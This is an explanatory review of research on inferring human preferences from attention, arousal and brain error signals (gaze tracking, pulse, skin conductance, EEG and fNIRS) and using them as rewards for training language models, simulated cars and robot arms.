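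The formula is only an approximation, because bad things do not always attract attention. In an experiment reported in *Salience memories formed by value, novelty and aversiveness jointly shape object responses*, two monkeys learned that some objects led to an unpleasant salty taste and others to a time-out. Given a choice between one of these objects and a neutral one, they avoided the salty object 88% of the time and the time-out object 78% of the time, so they clearly disliked both outcomes. But when they were free to look wherever they liked, neither kind of object drew more attention than a neutral one, although objects they associated with a puff of air did. An observer who relied on the monkeys' gaze would have missed their dislike of salt and time-outs.

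### Detecting what a person recognises

When something new or important appears, people pause and turn towards it, their hearts slow briefly, and their palms sweat slightly. Physiologists call this the orienting response. It weakens if the same sight or sound recurs without consequence, but it weakens more slowly for things with personal significance, such as the person's own name.

The concealed information test uses this response to check whether a suspect knows details of a crime that only someone involved should know. Suppose a burglar took a silver watch and the police have kept that out of the news. An examiner asks what the burglar took, lists a camera, a ring, a silver watch, a laptop and a necklace, and records how much the suspect sweats at each. A suspect who knows nothing about the burglary finds the five items equally plausible, so has a one in five chance of responding most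 strongly to the watch. With six such questions about different details, the chance that this suspect responds most strongly to the right item every time is 1 in 15,625.

The EEG version of the test measures the P300, a positive change in scalp voltage that begins to peak about 300 milliseconds after a person sees a rare item that means something to them. *Memory Detection with the Concealed Information Test* (Meijer, klein Selle and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of many studies to compare people who had the relevant knowledge with people who did not. The groups differed on average by 1.89 standard deviations on the P300, 1.55 on skin conductance and 0.89 on heart rate. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, a randomly chosen person with the knowledge would score higher than one without it about 91% of the time on the P300, 86% on skin conductance and 74% on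 heart rate.

Most of the evidence comes from laboratory studies in which people had no strong reason to beat the test. Rosenfeld, Soskins and colleagues (2004), in *Simple, Effective Countermeasures to P300-Based Tests*, taught people to do something secretly, such as wiggling a toe inside a shoe, whenever certain irrelevant items appeared. This made the irrelevant items meaningful, so they produced a P300 too. In one version of the test, the detection rate for people with guilty knowledge fell from 82% to 18%. Researchers have since developed versions that are harder to defeat this way.

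The test works as well as it does because the examiner chooses items that don't differ in any way that matters to someone without the relevant knowledge. No item is louder, newer or more alarming than the rest, which rules out most other explanations for attention. A household robot could copy the design by showing its owner pictures of all the cups in the cupboard and recording the response to each.

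The robot would learn which cups the owner recognises as special. The burglar, the victim and the detective would all respond to the silver watch, though they feel very differently about it. Similarly, the owner might respond as strongly to a cup that a former husband left behind as to one that a friend made, so a robot that mistook recognition for affection would preserve both.

### Training language models on how people read

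Attention is more practical to record when people are reading. Chatbot users have to look at the answers, and most move a mouse as they read. Several research groups have tried to use these eye and mouse movements to predict which answers people prefer.

*Seeing Eye to AI* (2024) introduced GazeReward, an early proposal for adding gaze data to a reward model. The addition improved the model's predictions on existing datasets of human preferences. But the gaze data were synthetic, generated by software that predicted from an answer's text how long readers would spend on each word. Such predictions may capture useful facts about how people read in general, but they cannot show how a particular person reacted to a particular answer.

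For the OASST-ETC dataset, the same group then used a laboratory eye tracker to record the gaze of 24 real readers as they read answers written by language models. The researchers found that people read the answers they preferred differently from those they rejected. This is better evidence about reactions, but as Chang and colleagues point out, it required special equipment and did not track the mouse.

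Chang and colleagues wanted to know what ordinary computers could record. They recruited workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk website and excluded those whose work was poor. This left data from 59 people and 1,336 question-and-answer exchanges. The workers chose topics they wanted to know more about and asked popular language models questions. In 695 of the exchanges, they saw two answers side by side and said which they preferred. In the others, they saw one answer at a time. About ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse's position and a webcam estimate of where the person was looking.

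The researchers turned these recordings into numerical features, including how long a worker spent on each answer, how far into it they got, and where in the text they were at successive moments. They then trained a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict from these features which answer each worker had preferred. In general, the further workers read into an answer, the more likely they were to prefer it, although the effect levelled off once they had read most of it.

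Reward models that saw only the text predicted people's preferences correctly about 55% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The random forest reached 64%, but this probably overstates the benefit, because the researchers chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the test examples. Without that selection, the forest was right 61% of the time, which is still a modest improvement over the text-only models.

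The mouse was more useful than the webcam. Removing the mouse features lowered accuracy to 61%, while removing the gaze features lowered it only to 63%. Chang and colleagues trace part of this to the design of their website. Long answers did not fit in their boxes, so people had to move the mouse into a box and scroll to keep reading. The mouse therefore followed the gaze closely with medium and long answers, but the two were only weakly related with short answers, where the forest relied much more on gaze. The mouse features might be of little use on a phone or on a page that people scroll with the keyboard.

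Where an answer appeared on the screen also changed how people read it. They read the answer on the left faster than the one on the right. On the right they focused on the opening words, while on the left they focused on the end of the first line and the beginning of the next few. A system that treated attention to a sentence as a sign of its importance could therefore score the same sentence differently depending on its position. Reading habits also varied a great deal from person to person. Some people read steadily to the end, some kept going back, and some hardly read the answers at all.

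Chang and colleagues then tested whether better predictions would produce better language models. They took eight small models, trained them first to imitate the collected answers, and then trained them further on the preferences that each reward model had predicted. Another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, scored the answers from 1 to 10 before and after this second stage:

| Source of the preferences | Accuracy of prediction | Average gain in score |
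|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 55% | 0.12 |
| Features without the mouse | 61% | 0.11 |
| Features without gaze | 63% | 0.35 |
| Features with both | 64% | 0.19 |
| The workers' own stated preferences | – | 0.11 |

The most accurate predictor did not produce the largest gain, which was nearly three times the gain from text alone. Adding gaze data made the predictions slightly better but the trained models worse, so a small improvement in predicting preferences is not a reliable sign that training on the predictions will produce better models. Chang and colleagues suspect that the forest had fitted noise in the webcam data.

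Predictions based on mouse movements did better than people's own stated preferences, but the two were used in different training procedures. The predictions came with a measure of confidence, which the stated preferences lacked, so training on the predictions could give more weight to clear cases. The result therefore does not show that a person's mouse movements are a better guide to what they want than their answer to a direct question.

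In a small check, human judges also compared one of the eight models' answers to 30 prompts. They preferred the answers from the version trained on combined mouse and gaze features to those from the version trained on text alone, but they did not agree closely with one another. The check did not include the mouse-only version, which had the largest gain.

This method also depends on explicit feedback. The forest could learn what a long pause or a quick scroll meant only because the workers had stated a preference for each answer. The workers also knew as they read that they would have to judge the answers, so people reading for their own purposes may move the mouse quite differently. And since the forest can score an answer only from a recording of someone reading it, each further round of training would require people to read new answers.

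## Arousal: the strength of a reaction without its direction

A gaze recording shows what a person looked at, but not how strongly they reacted to it. Pulse and sweat sensors measure arousal, the intensity of a bodily or emotional reaction, but they don't show what caused the reaction or whether it was pleasant.

### How the body produces arousal

The autonomic nervous system controls the heart, blood vessels and sweat glands without deliberate effort. Its sympathetic branch prepares the body for action by speeding up the heart, narrowing the blood vessels in the fingers and making the palms sweat. The parasympathetic branch slows the heart. According to *A healthy heart is not a metronome*, a 20-year-old's heart would beat about 107 times a minute without input from either branch, while the average resting rate is about 75. A pulse can therefore quicken because sympathetic nerves become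 more active or because parasympathetic nerves become less active.

Parasympathetic nerves change the heart rate in under a second. Sympathetic nerves take longer. The same review gives more than five seconds, while *Transient autonomic responses during sustained attention* gives 2.5 seconds for the heart and 5 for the blood vessels. The heart also smooths out sympathetic signals, as *Publication guidelines for human heart rate and heart rate variability studies* explains, so the effects of two alarms in quick succession can blur together. A warning signal first slows the heart briefly and then speeds it up, so a system that checked the pulse only once might record either change.

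Sweat is simpler in one respect, because only the sympathetic branch controls it. *Electrodermal Activity (EDA) Morphologies and Prediction of Engagement* reports that skin conductance took an average of 2.9 seconds to change when a grey screen gave way to a video, ranging from 2.0 seconds for one video to 4.0 for another. These quick responses are added to a baseline that drifts slowly and differs from person to person, so the same reading can mean different things in different people.

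Fear, delight, effort and heat can all produce the same change because the body responds to them with the same organs. Someone running from a dog and someone running to meet a friend both need more blood in their muscles. Sweat glands mainly cool the body, although those on the palms also respond to emotion. Researchers have looked for a distinctive bodily pattern for each emotion, but *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* cites a meta-analysis that failed to confirm these patterns.

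### Arousal and valence

Psychologists often describe emotions using two dimensions. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal runs from sleepy to alert. *There is no happiness in positive affect* traces this arrangement to James Russell's circumplex model, which treats each emotion as a combination of the two. *The Confrustion Constellation* gives an example for each quarter of the model:

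| | Unpleasant | Pleasant |
|---|---|---|
| High arousal | Anxious | Happy |
| Low arousal | Sad | Relaxed |

A skin sensor can help to show how strong a reaction is, but not whether it is positive or negative (its valence). Heart rate and facial movement, however, carry some information about valence, according to the review that cites the meta-analysis.

The lower row shows that arousal also differs from what neuroscientists call salience, which is the size of a thing's value regardless of its sign. A woman grieving for her father may sit quietly with a slow pulse and dry palms. A system that equated arousal with importance would rate her loss as unimportant.

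Gambling experiments show that skin conductance can reveal little about the direction of a reaction. In *Multiple timescales of temporal context in risky choice*, researchers compared the skin responses of 46 people after they won a gamble, lost one or took a safe option. The averages were 0.170, 0.167 and 0.159 microsiemens, with no reliable difference between any two. The concealed information test can still work because the examiner only wants to know whether the suspect recognises the watch.

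### Training a car on a driver's pulse

*Visceral Machines* (McDuff and Kapoor, 2018) used arousal to train a simulated car. A car that learns by trial and error may receive a penalty only when it crashes, and must then determine which earlier moves caused the crash. Human drivers often tense up well before a crash, and McDuff and Kapoor wanted to give the car the same early warning.

The researchers recruited two men and two women with at least seven years' driving experience. Each drove a simulated car around a maze of walls and ramps for about 20 minutes, looking for the exit, while an optical sensor on one finger recorded the driver's pulse. The researchers were interested in the pulse's amplitude, how much the volume of blood in the finger changes with each beat. When a person is startled or afraid, the vessels narrow and the amplitude shrinks. In one recording, the amplitude started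 shrinking before the driver hit a wall.

The researchers scaled the amplitude from 0 to 1 and trained a neural network to predict it from the driver's view. The network predicted low amplitudes, meaning high arousal, for tight turns and for views close to a wall. Once trained, it could estimate arousal in new situations without needing a driver.

They then mixed the prediction with the reward for the task:

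R = λr + (1 − λ)p

Here r is the task reward, p is the predicted pulse amplitude, and λ sets the balance between them. The car ignores the pulse at λ = 1 and ignores the task reward at λ = 0. Suppose that taking a corner fast earns a task reward of 0.8 with a predicted amplitude of 0.2, while taking it slowly earns 0.4 with an amplitude of 0.7. At λ = 1, the car does better by going fast. At λ = 0.25, the fast corner is worth 0.35 and the slow one 0.63, so the car does better by slowing down.

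McDuff and Kapoor tested this on three tasks: keeping up speed, getting far from the starting point, and reaching a goal. A crash subtracted 10 points and ended the attempt. On all three, cars that used a mixture learned faster than cars that used only the task reward, and a λ of around 0.25 worked well. When λ was too low, the car avoided crashes by hardly moving.

The researchers used the length of an attempt as a measure of caution, since a crash ended the attempt, and did not count collisions directly. Attempts became longer sooner when the pulse had more weight. On the distance task, they did not keep getting longer, because the car learned to drive faster as well as further. In another version, the weight on the pulse was 1 in the first attempt, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third, and so on. This produced longer attempts than a fixed λ of 0.25, which suggests that the pulse was most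 useful when the car knew almost nothing.

To test whether the network had only learned to recognise nearby walls, McDuff and Kapoor replaced its prediction with a reward based on the car's exact distance from the wall. The version trained on the pulse earned more reward and lasted longer. They suggest that the network had picked up subtler dangers, such as turning at high speed, but they tested only one distance formula, on one of the three tasks.

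It is unclear how much the pulse itself contributed. Because p is never negative, a car that receives it at every step collects more reward the longer it survives, even if p has nothing to do with danger. The distance reward has the same property and did worse, which is some evidence that the pulse itself helped, but a network trained on shuffled pulse recordings would have been a better test.

Second, the network's predictions were rough. The main results come from one driver's network, which had the largest error of the four (0.189 on a scale from 0 to 1), though the researchers obtained similar results with the others. Their baseline, random guessing, had an error of 0.339. If the random guesses ranged evenly from 0 to 1, answering 0.5 every time would have given an error of about 0.18, slightly lower than the network's. The network could still have ranked situations usefully, since choosing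 between two moves depends more on which is more dangerous than on the exact amplitude.

### Choosing the direction

McDuff and Kapoor decided that a small pulse was bad when they rewarded the car for a large one. Nothing in the pulse recordings showed that it was. If they had replaced p with 1 − p, the same recordings would have trained the car to seek out near misses.

Their choice made sense in the maze. The drivers were sitting down, little besides the walls was likely to arouse them, and all four later said the task was at least a little stressful. On a real road, a driver's pulse might change because of good news on the phone, an argument in the back seat or the afternoon sun. Some dangers also fail to arouse people. A drowsy driver on an empty motorway is calm, and so is one who has not noticed the ice. A learner may be tense at a safe junction, and a car trained on the learner's pulse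 would tend to avoid that junction.

The assumption fails for a thrill-seeker, even though the danger and the arousal are both real. Someone who queues for a roller coaster wants the pounding heart, and a system that minimised their arousal would keep them off the ride. Maximising arousal instead would work for them but would be cruel to the terrified friend they brought along. One setting per person wouldn't be enough either, because the thrill-seeker may love speed on a racetrack and hate it with a baby in the car.

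A later system uses the same kind of signal to measure exertion rather than fear. *PulseRide* (2025) describes a robotic wheelchair that uses reinforcement learning to control how hard its user works. It first records the user's resting heart rate, then sets personal thresholds between moderate, transitional and extreme effort. These thresholds are part of the reward during 20 minutes of training. Exertion is a safer interpretation of a faster heart rate here, because the user is pushing a wheelchair and the designers want to control effort.

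Other researchers have looked for signals that carry more information about direction. Some have built rewards from smiles or, for driving, from brain responses. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025) tries to link changes in the brain's blood oxygen to how well a machine is performing.

### Mistaking the source

People can be wrong about what caused their arousal, so asking them may not reveal what it means. The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that Donald Dutton and Arthur Aron published in 1974. *Preliminary experimental support for a vulnerability theory of emotional bonding* reports that an attractive woman stopped men on either a suspension bridge that swayed 230 feet above the Capilano River in Canada or a solid wooden bridge 10 feet above it, and had them write short stories. Men on the high bridge put more sexual content into their stories, and more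 of them telephoned her afterwards. Dutton and Aron concluded that the men had mistaken some of their fear for attraction.

The comparison between the bridges is weak evidence by itself, because the men chose which one to cross. Those on the high bridge may have already been bolder, and so more likely to telephone a stranger. But other experiments provide similar evidence. *The ecology of human fear* describes one in which Schachter and Singer gave people a supposed vitamin injection that actually raised their arousal. They concluded that people search their surroundings for an explanation of what they feel, whether or not the surroundings caused it.

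*Misattribution of musical arousal increases sexual attraction towards opposite-sex faces in females* describes two later studies. In one, people found a photograph of an average-looking person more attractive if they saw it after a roller-coaster ride than if they saw it before. In the other, White and colleagues played men a comedy tape, a gruesome description of a mutilation or a passage from a textbook. Both the comedy and the gore made the men like an attractive woman more and an unattractive woman less, so the arousal strengthened whatever reaction they would have had anyway.

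*Error-Related Negativity and the Misattribution of State-Anxiety Following Errors* reports a failure to reproduce one misattribution effect on the brain's response to mistakes. The bridge study tested something different, so this failure is not direct evidence against it, but it is a reason not to assume that misattribution happens everywhere.

Misattribution could also distort the ratings that researchers use to calibrate their sensors. Suppose a person runs up four flights of stairs, and their household robot then hands them a coffee and asks them to rate it. If White and colleagues are right, the run could make good coffee seem better and bad coffee worse. The stairs would then have influenced the person's deliberate judgment as well as their racing pulse.

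### Do people react before they know?

Arousal would be much better evidence if people's bodily reactions to good and bad options differed before they knew which was which, because a sensor might then reveal what was good for someone before they could say so. The neurologist Antonio Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis allows for this. It holds that emotional reactions to past outcomes become attached to the options that led to them, and that the resulting bodily signals (or the brain's representations of them) help people choose well, sometimes without their noticing.

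Damasio, Antoine Bechara and their colleagues tested the idea with a card game called the Iowa Gambling Task. Players start with a loan of $2,000 in play money and draw 100 cards from four decks, without knowing how the decks work:

| Deck | Win on every card | Losses in the first ten cards | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
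| C | $50 | Five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

*Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997) measured players' skin conductance just before they chose a deck to draw from. The researchers also stopped the game after 20 cards, and every ten cards after that, to ask players what they knew and felt about the game. Healthy players seemed to start favouring the good decks, and sweating more before drawing from the bad ones, before they had a hunch about which were which. On average, the hunch came at around card 50. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, never developed the anticipatory sweating. Some of them worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them.

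Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the questions had been too vague to uncover what players knew. They asked 20 students to rate each deck, estimate its wins and losses, and name the one deck they would keep. They also judged each choice by the cards that player had already seen, because deck B is the most profitable until its ninth card. From the first round of questions, after 20 cards, most players could identify one of the decks that had given them the best results so far. Their answers showed this knowledge more reliably than their choices did. Another 20 students, who were asked the original questions, gave results like those from 1997.

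Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that their hypothesis was about whether emotional signals help people decide, not whether people also have conscious knowledge. They asked why, if knowledge causes the sweating, patients who knew which decks were bad did not sweat. Maia and McClelland answered that there were simpler explanations, for example that the patients might have trouble abandoning a deck that starts well and then turns bad. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at first, such patients played about as well as healthy people. Bechara and colleagues maintain that abandoning a deck requires an emotional signal to stop.

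Maia and McClelland had not measured sweating, so they could not show whether it came before knowledge. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, measured both in 32 people. Most players knew enough to choose well by about card 40, and until then their sweating before choosing did not differ reliably between good and bad decks. The sample was small for detecting a subtle effect, but the original evidence was also weak. Fernie and Tunney point out that the difference in anticipatory sweating reported in 1997 was never statistically significant.

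Pooling the research suggests at most a small effect. Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues (2019), in *Sweating the small stuff*, found a correlation of 0.22 between anticipatory sweating and good play across 15 studies. Across eight studies, the difference in sweating between bad and good decks corresponded to a correlation of 0.10, which explains about 1% of the variation. Even that may be too high, because they thought studies with positive results were probably published more often.

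The design of the game also makes the sweating hard to interpret. The bad decks have larger wins and larger losses than the good ones, so players might sweat before choosing them because more is at stake, not because the decks are bad. Simonovic and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Tomb and colleagues, in which players sweated more before good choices. In *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities*, Wright and Rakow (2023) removed the difference in stakes. Their players chose between two machines that both paid +10 or −10 and differed only in how often they paid +10. Sweating before a choice did not reliably predict whether it was a good one in either of their two experiments, which had 36 people each.

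Healthy players may not play the original game very well. In *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022) found that students who heard the original questions drew 27 of their 100 cards from deck B, slightly more than expected by chance, but only 14 from deck A. The two decks lose the same amount overall, but nine out of ten cards in B win money. Neither bodily signals nor conscious knowledge kept these players away from a deck that was losing them money.

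### Feeling one's own heartbeat

Bodily reactions might still influence decisions after people know the odds. Most people are loss averse: they give losses more weight than equal gains. Someone who counts losses double would refuse a coin toss to win £15 or lose £10, because ½ × 15 − ½ × 2 × 10 is −2.5. Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) review evidence that loss aversion is related to arousal. Sokol-Hessner and colleagues (2015) found that people who were better at sensing their body's internal state, which psychologists usually test by asking them to detect their own heartbeat, were more loss averse. In an earlier experiment, strategies for controlling emotion reduced both loss aversion and the bodily response to losses.

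The second result makes it harder to infer values from arousal. If people can become calmer about a loss and then accept a bet they would have refused, their earlier arousal may have influenced how they weighed the loss rather than simply showing how much it mattered to them. The 2015 correlation fits both explanations. People who feel their hearts pounding may overestimate losses, or people who care more about losses may have learned to notice their hearts.

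The usual tests of heartbeat awareness are also poor. In one, people count their heartbeats without touching their pulse, and anyone who knows their heart rate can score well by estimating the time. In another, people judge whether tones coincide with their heartbeats. *Individual Differences in Heartbeat‐Tone Synchronicity Judgments* (Adams, Palmer and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 people who could feel their heartbeat at a consistent delay. Between 54% and 98% of them felt it at a moment that matched neither the tones meant to be in time nor those meant to be out of time, depending on how precise the researchers assumed people's timing to be. The test could therefore classify many people who can feel their heartbeat as unable to do so.

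These problems affect *Interoceptive Ability Predicts Survival on a London Trading Floor*, which reports that financial traders scored 78 on a heartbeat-counting test, compared with 67 for people who did not trade, and that higher scores went with higher profits among 16 of the traders. A trader who knew their usual heart rate from a fitness watch could do well on that test without feeling their heartbeat.

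## Error: brain responses to mistakes as a training signal

Brain recordings seem to give some evidence of what a person is reacting to and whether they mind, which a racing pulse does not. Within about half a second of making or noticing a mistake, people show a brief change in scalp voltage called the error-related potential (ErrP). It comes so quickly that an observer can often tell which event caused it. Because mistakes are usually bad, the ErrP also seems to distinguish bad events from good ones, which arousal does not. Several research groups have therefore used it to signal errors to robots, although neuroscientists disagree about whether it indicates that something was bad or only that it was unexpected.

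### What an error does to the EEG

*Errare machinale est* (2014), a review of how engineers use ErrPs, traces them to experiments in the early 1990s. People had to choose a response as fast as they could. When they chose wrongly, the voltage over the front and centre of the scalp became more negative 50 to 100 milliseconds later. A positive wave followed further back on the head, and its size depended partly on whether people knew they had made a mistake.

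Researchers have since found similar responses in other situations:

- When people learn that a choice has turned out badly, the voltage becomes more negative 200 to 300 milliseconds after the news. This wave is the feedback-related negativity, or FRN.
- When people give a command and the machine does something else, such as moving a cursor left instead of right, a positive peak appears after about 200 milliseconds, a larger negative one after 250 and a larger positive one after 320.
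- People also respond when they watch someone else make a mistake, or a machine that they do not control.

Most of these responses probably start in or near the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, but their shapes vary widely. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, a later review, describes experiments in which people who watched a cursor go the wrong way showed peaks at 200, 260 and 330 milliseconds. People who watched a robot go wrong showed only a positive peak at 300 milliseconds and a negative one at 400. The reviewers abandoned an attempt to work out which waves to expect from each kind of error.

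Part of the reason is how researchers define the signal. The response to one error is small compared with the rest of the brain's activity, so they average the recordings of many errors, average the recordings of many correct actions, and subtract the second average from the first. Any difference between the two counts as part of the ErrP, including differences in surprise or attention. The reviewers point out that the exact meaning of each wave does not matter for most engineering purposes. It matters much more for finding out what someone wants than for correcting a cursor.

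### Detecting one error at a time

A robot needs to detect the response to a single mistake, because it cannot wait for someone to watch the same mistake fifty times. To calibrate a classifier, researchers have a person in an EEG cap watch a machine take actions they know to be right or wrong. Software extracts the half-second or so of EEG after each action and learns which voltage patterns follow the wrong ones. When the person later watches a new action, the classifier estimates the probability that the recording contains an ErrP.

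*Errare machinale est* reports accuracies of about 80% in several early experiments. Some classifiers worked equally well several months after calibration. When six people monitored a cursor, a simulated robot and a real one, their ErrPs kept roughly the same shape and size, though the peaks came at different times. People tend to show smaller responses when they only watch a device than when they control it, which is a drawback for training robots on bystanders' responses.

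Accuracies in more recent studies can be higher, but they need careful reading. In *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency* (2026), Liu, Yin and colleagues had 12 people watch an agent move through a maze and press a button whenever it disobeyed an arrow. Their best classifier was right between 82% and 91% of the time, depending on what else people heard and felt. For example, accuracy was 82% when a tone contradicted the arrow and 88% when the two agreed. However, the researchers centred their recordings of errors on the button press, and their recordings of correct actions on the moment the agent reached a junction, when nobody was pressing the button. The classifier may therefore have learned partly to detect the finger movement.

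### From a detection to a reward

The simplest way to turn a detection into a reward is to give the robot 1 if the classifier finds no ErrP and 0 if it finds one. A graded version uses the classifier's estimated probability of an error, p, and adds it to whatever reward the task already provides:

R = r + α(0.5 − p)

Here r is the task reward and α sets how much the brain signal counts. With α at 0.3, an action loses 0.12 if the classifier gives it a 90% probability of being an error, and gains 0.09 if that probability is 20%. A probability of 50% leaves the reward unchanged, so the classifier does no harm when its output is uninformative.

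Classifiers make mistakes, and these matter more when the robot makes few. Suppose that a detector is right 75% of the time, both when the robot errs and when it does not:

| Errors in 1,000 actions | Errors detected | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 375 | 125 | 75% |
| 100 | 75 | 225 | 25% |
| 20 | 15 | 245 | 6% |

The detector is equally good in every row, but a better robot takes more correct actions, so more of them set off false alarms. A robot that made 100 errors and undid every action that set off an alarm would undo three good actions for each bad one. Undoing works better when errors are common. *Errare machinale est* describes a live test in which two people steered a cursor by imagining movements, and the system got the intended movement wrong about 30% of the time. Using an ErrP detector with 80% accuracy to undo wrong movements cut this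 to less than 9%.

A robot that learns from rewards can also cope better with false alarms because it can average over many attempts. If it receives 1 for no alarm and 0 for an alarm, a correct action earns 0.75 on average and a wrong one 0.25, however rare errors are. After one try of each, the wrong action will look better about 6% of the time, and the two will tie 38% of the time. More tries make the ranking more reliable if the detector's mistakes are random. If a person is always startled by a particular correct movement, repetition will only make the robot more confident that the movement is wrong.

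Ordinary accuracy is also misleading when errors are rare. If 20 of 1,000 actions are errors, a detector that never flags one is right 98% of the time. Researchers therefore often report balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on errors and accuracy on correct actions, which is 50% for this detector.

### Learning gestures from live feedback

In 2017, researchers in Bremen, Germany, used live ErrPs as the only reward for a robot arm. The arm could move left, right or forward, and it had to learn which of three hand gestures matched each movement. People made a gesture and watched the arm move while the classifier checked for an ErrP, so they did not have to report its mistakes.

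The learning algorithm treated each gesture as a separate decision. For every possible movement, it estimated the reward from the hand's position, added a bonus if that estimate was still uncertain, and chose the movement with the highest total. The bonus made it try movements whose rewards were still uncertain.

Each person first watched 360 programmed movements, 40 of them wrong, so that the researchers could calibrate the classifier. During the live test, the classifier checked two slightly different windows of the recording for an ErrP after each movement. The arm received a reward of 1 only if neither window contained one. This rule catches more errors but produces more false alarms. It was probably worthwhile, because missed errors generally harmed the arm's learning more than false alarms did.

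Seven people took part with a simulated arm and seven with a real one, including two who did both. Balanced accuracy averaged 91% with the simulated arm, ranging from 84% to 99% across participants, and 90% with the real arm, ranging from 73% to 98%. The simulated arm made significantly fewer errors in the second half of the session than in the first. The real arm also seemed to improve, but the researchers did not test this statistically because its later period contained only 15 movements.

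However, the researchers had already given the arm examples of each gesture from another person, with perfect feedback, so that it would not get nearly everything wrong at first. They tried it without this preparation on only one person, and it still learned steadily, with a balanced accuracy of 85%.

With the real arm, people chose which gesture to make, and no instruction on a screen showed the right answer. Whether the arm made the right movement depended only on what the person had meant. This makes the experiment a better test than most of whether a machine can learn what someone wants from brain signals. But it could not separate brain responses to unwanted movements from responses to unexpected ones, because any movement the person had not asked for was both.

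### Replaying old recordings

Other researchers have applied ErrPs to games. *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* cites 2021 work by Xu and colleagues as evidence that ErrPs can make training more efficient. But games often allow only a few moves, so they do not show whether the signal would help a robot whose joints can move in countless ways.

Kim and colleagues tried this with a simulated arm that had to pick up a can and put it down at a marked spot without hitting the objects around it. They compared three rewards. The sparse reward covered only success and collisions, while the dense one also rewarded the arm for staying close to an ideal path. The third added 1 − p to the sparse reward, so the arm earned more when the classifier rated an error as unlikely. In the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 0% of attempts with the sparse reward, 54% with the dense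 one and 39% with the added brain signal.

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025), a follow-up, used the centred reward, 0.5 − p, on a similar task and varied its weight. The arm succeeded 22% of the time without brain signals, 37% at a weight of 0.3 and 14% at 0.5. At 0.5 it also had the fewest collisions on average, perhaps because it had become too cautious to finish the task. In the first experiment, the highest weight tested, 0.7, worked best. There is no obvious rule for choosing the weight in advance, and success varied so much between attempts in both experiments that the exact ranking of weights may not replicate.

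The follow-up also tested whether the method depended on a person with unusually clear brain signals. The researchers repeated the training with recordings from each of 12 people, five times per person, at a weight of 0.3. For nearly all of them, the arm learned faster than with the sparse reward alone, even when the classifier was only moderately accurate. This is encouraging, but the 12 tests were not fully independent. The researchers trained each person's classifier on data from the other 11 people, so any two classifiers shared ten of those 11.

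Nobody watched the arm in either experiment. The recordings came from a public dataset by Ehrlich and Cheng, whose 12 participants had reacted to a different robot's errors. Both papers describe feeding these recordings to the classifier in sequence as the arm moved, but neither explains how the researchers matched a recording to what the arm was doing at that moment. If they did not match them, the reward contained no information about the arm's mistakes. If they did, some rule must have identified the mistakes first, and the arm was learning from that rule, with the participants' brain activity adding noise. In that case, the experiments show that an arm can learn from a signal about as noisy as an ErrP, but not that it learned anyone's preferences, since the participants never saw the arm and could not have formed preferences about how it moved.

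### Slower signals, and conversation

fNIRS, the blood-oxygen measure, lags 5 to 7 seconds behind events. It cannot easily single out one wrong movement, but it might follow a longer stretch of good or bad performance.

*Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* reports fNIRS brain recordings from 25 people who watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander and a bird flying between pipes. Each person did some of the tasks. In the watching tasks, the program sometimes made the agent fail on purpose. Classifiers used the recordings to tell good performance from poor and scored 67% on average, where guessing would give 50%. They scored 46% when distinguishing three levels of performance, where guessing would give 33%.

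On people they had not been trained on, the classifiers did about as well as guessing, scoring 44% to 54% on the two-way task. Adding a fifth of the new person's data to the training set raised this to 52% to 57%. The first scores may also have been too high, because the researchers cut the recordings into overlapping windows. If windows that shared several seconds of data were in both the training and test sets, the classifiers were tested partly on data they had been trained on.

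The researchers did not train an agent in that study, but they did in the next, *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026). They again used existing recordings, from 21 people, to train a simulated arm to pick up a cube and place it. Each recording was paired with the exact robot movement the person had been watching or controlling, so it was clear what the recording referred to.

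They fed the classifier's output into the learning algorithm at different points. Adding it to the reward made little or no difference. The output helped modestly when it determined which past experiences the arm revisited most often, and it helped most when it adjusted the arm's estimates of how much reward each action would eventually bring. The gains shrank when the researchers corrupted the classifier's output, which is good evidence that the gains came from the information in that output. Kim and colleagues report no such check for either of their experiments.

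It is less clear that the information was about what people thought. The researchers labelled each recording by how close the robot's action came to what a near-optimal program would have done, and they acknowledge that the person watching may have judged the action differently. If the best way to reach the cube had been a fast swing that alarmed everyone watching, the classifier would have learned to treat their alarm as a sign of good performance.

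Conversations with chatbots present a further problem because they have no single moment at which an answer becomes right or wrong. Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI*, tried to detect agreement while people talked with an AI. Two participants first watched a cursor jump around a grid and silently judged whether each jump was acceptable, given that the cursor was supposed to reach a target. EEG classifiers distinguished jumps towards the target from jumps away from it 67% and 64% of the time, above the 56% the researchers required to rule out guessing.

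The participants then heard sentences that ended as expected ("She chopped onions before adding them to the soup") or strangely ("While eating the soup, Ariel could taste the mold"). The classifier's output rose and fell throughout the conversation, with no clear response to the final words. The test had only two participants, so it shows little about whether the method could ever work.

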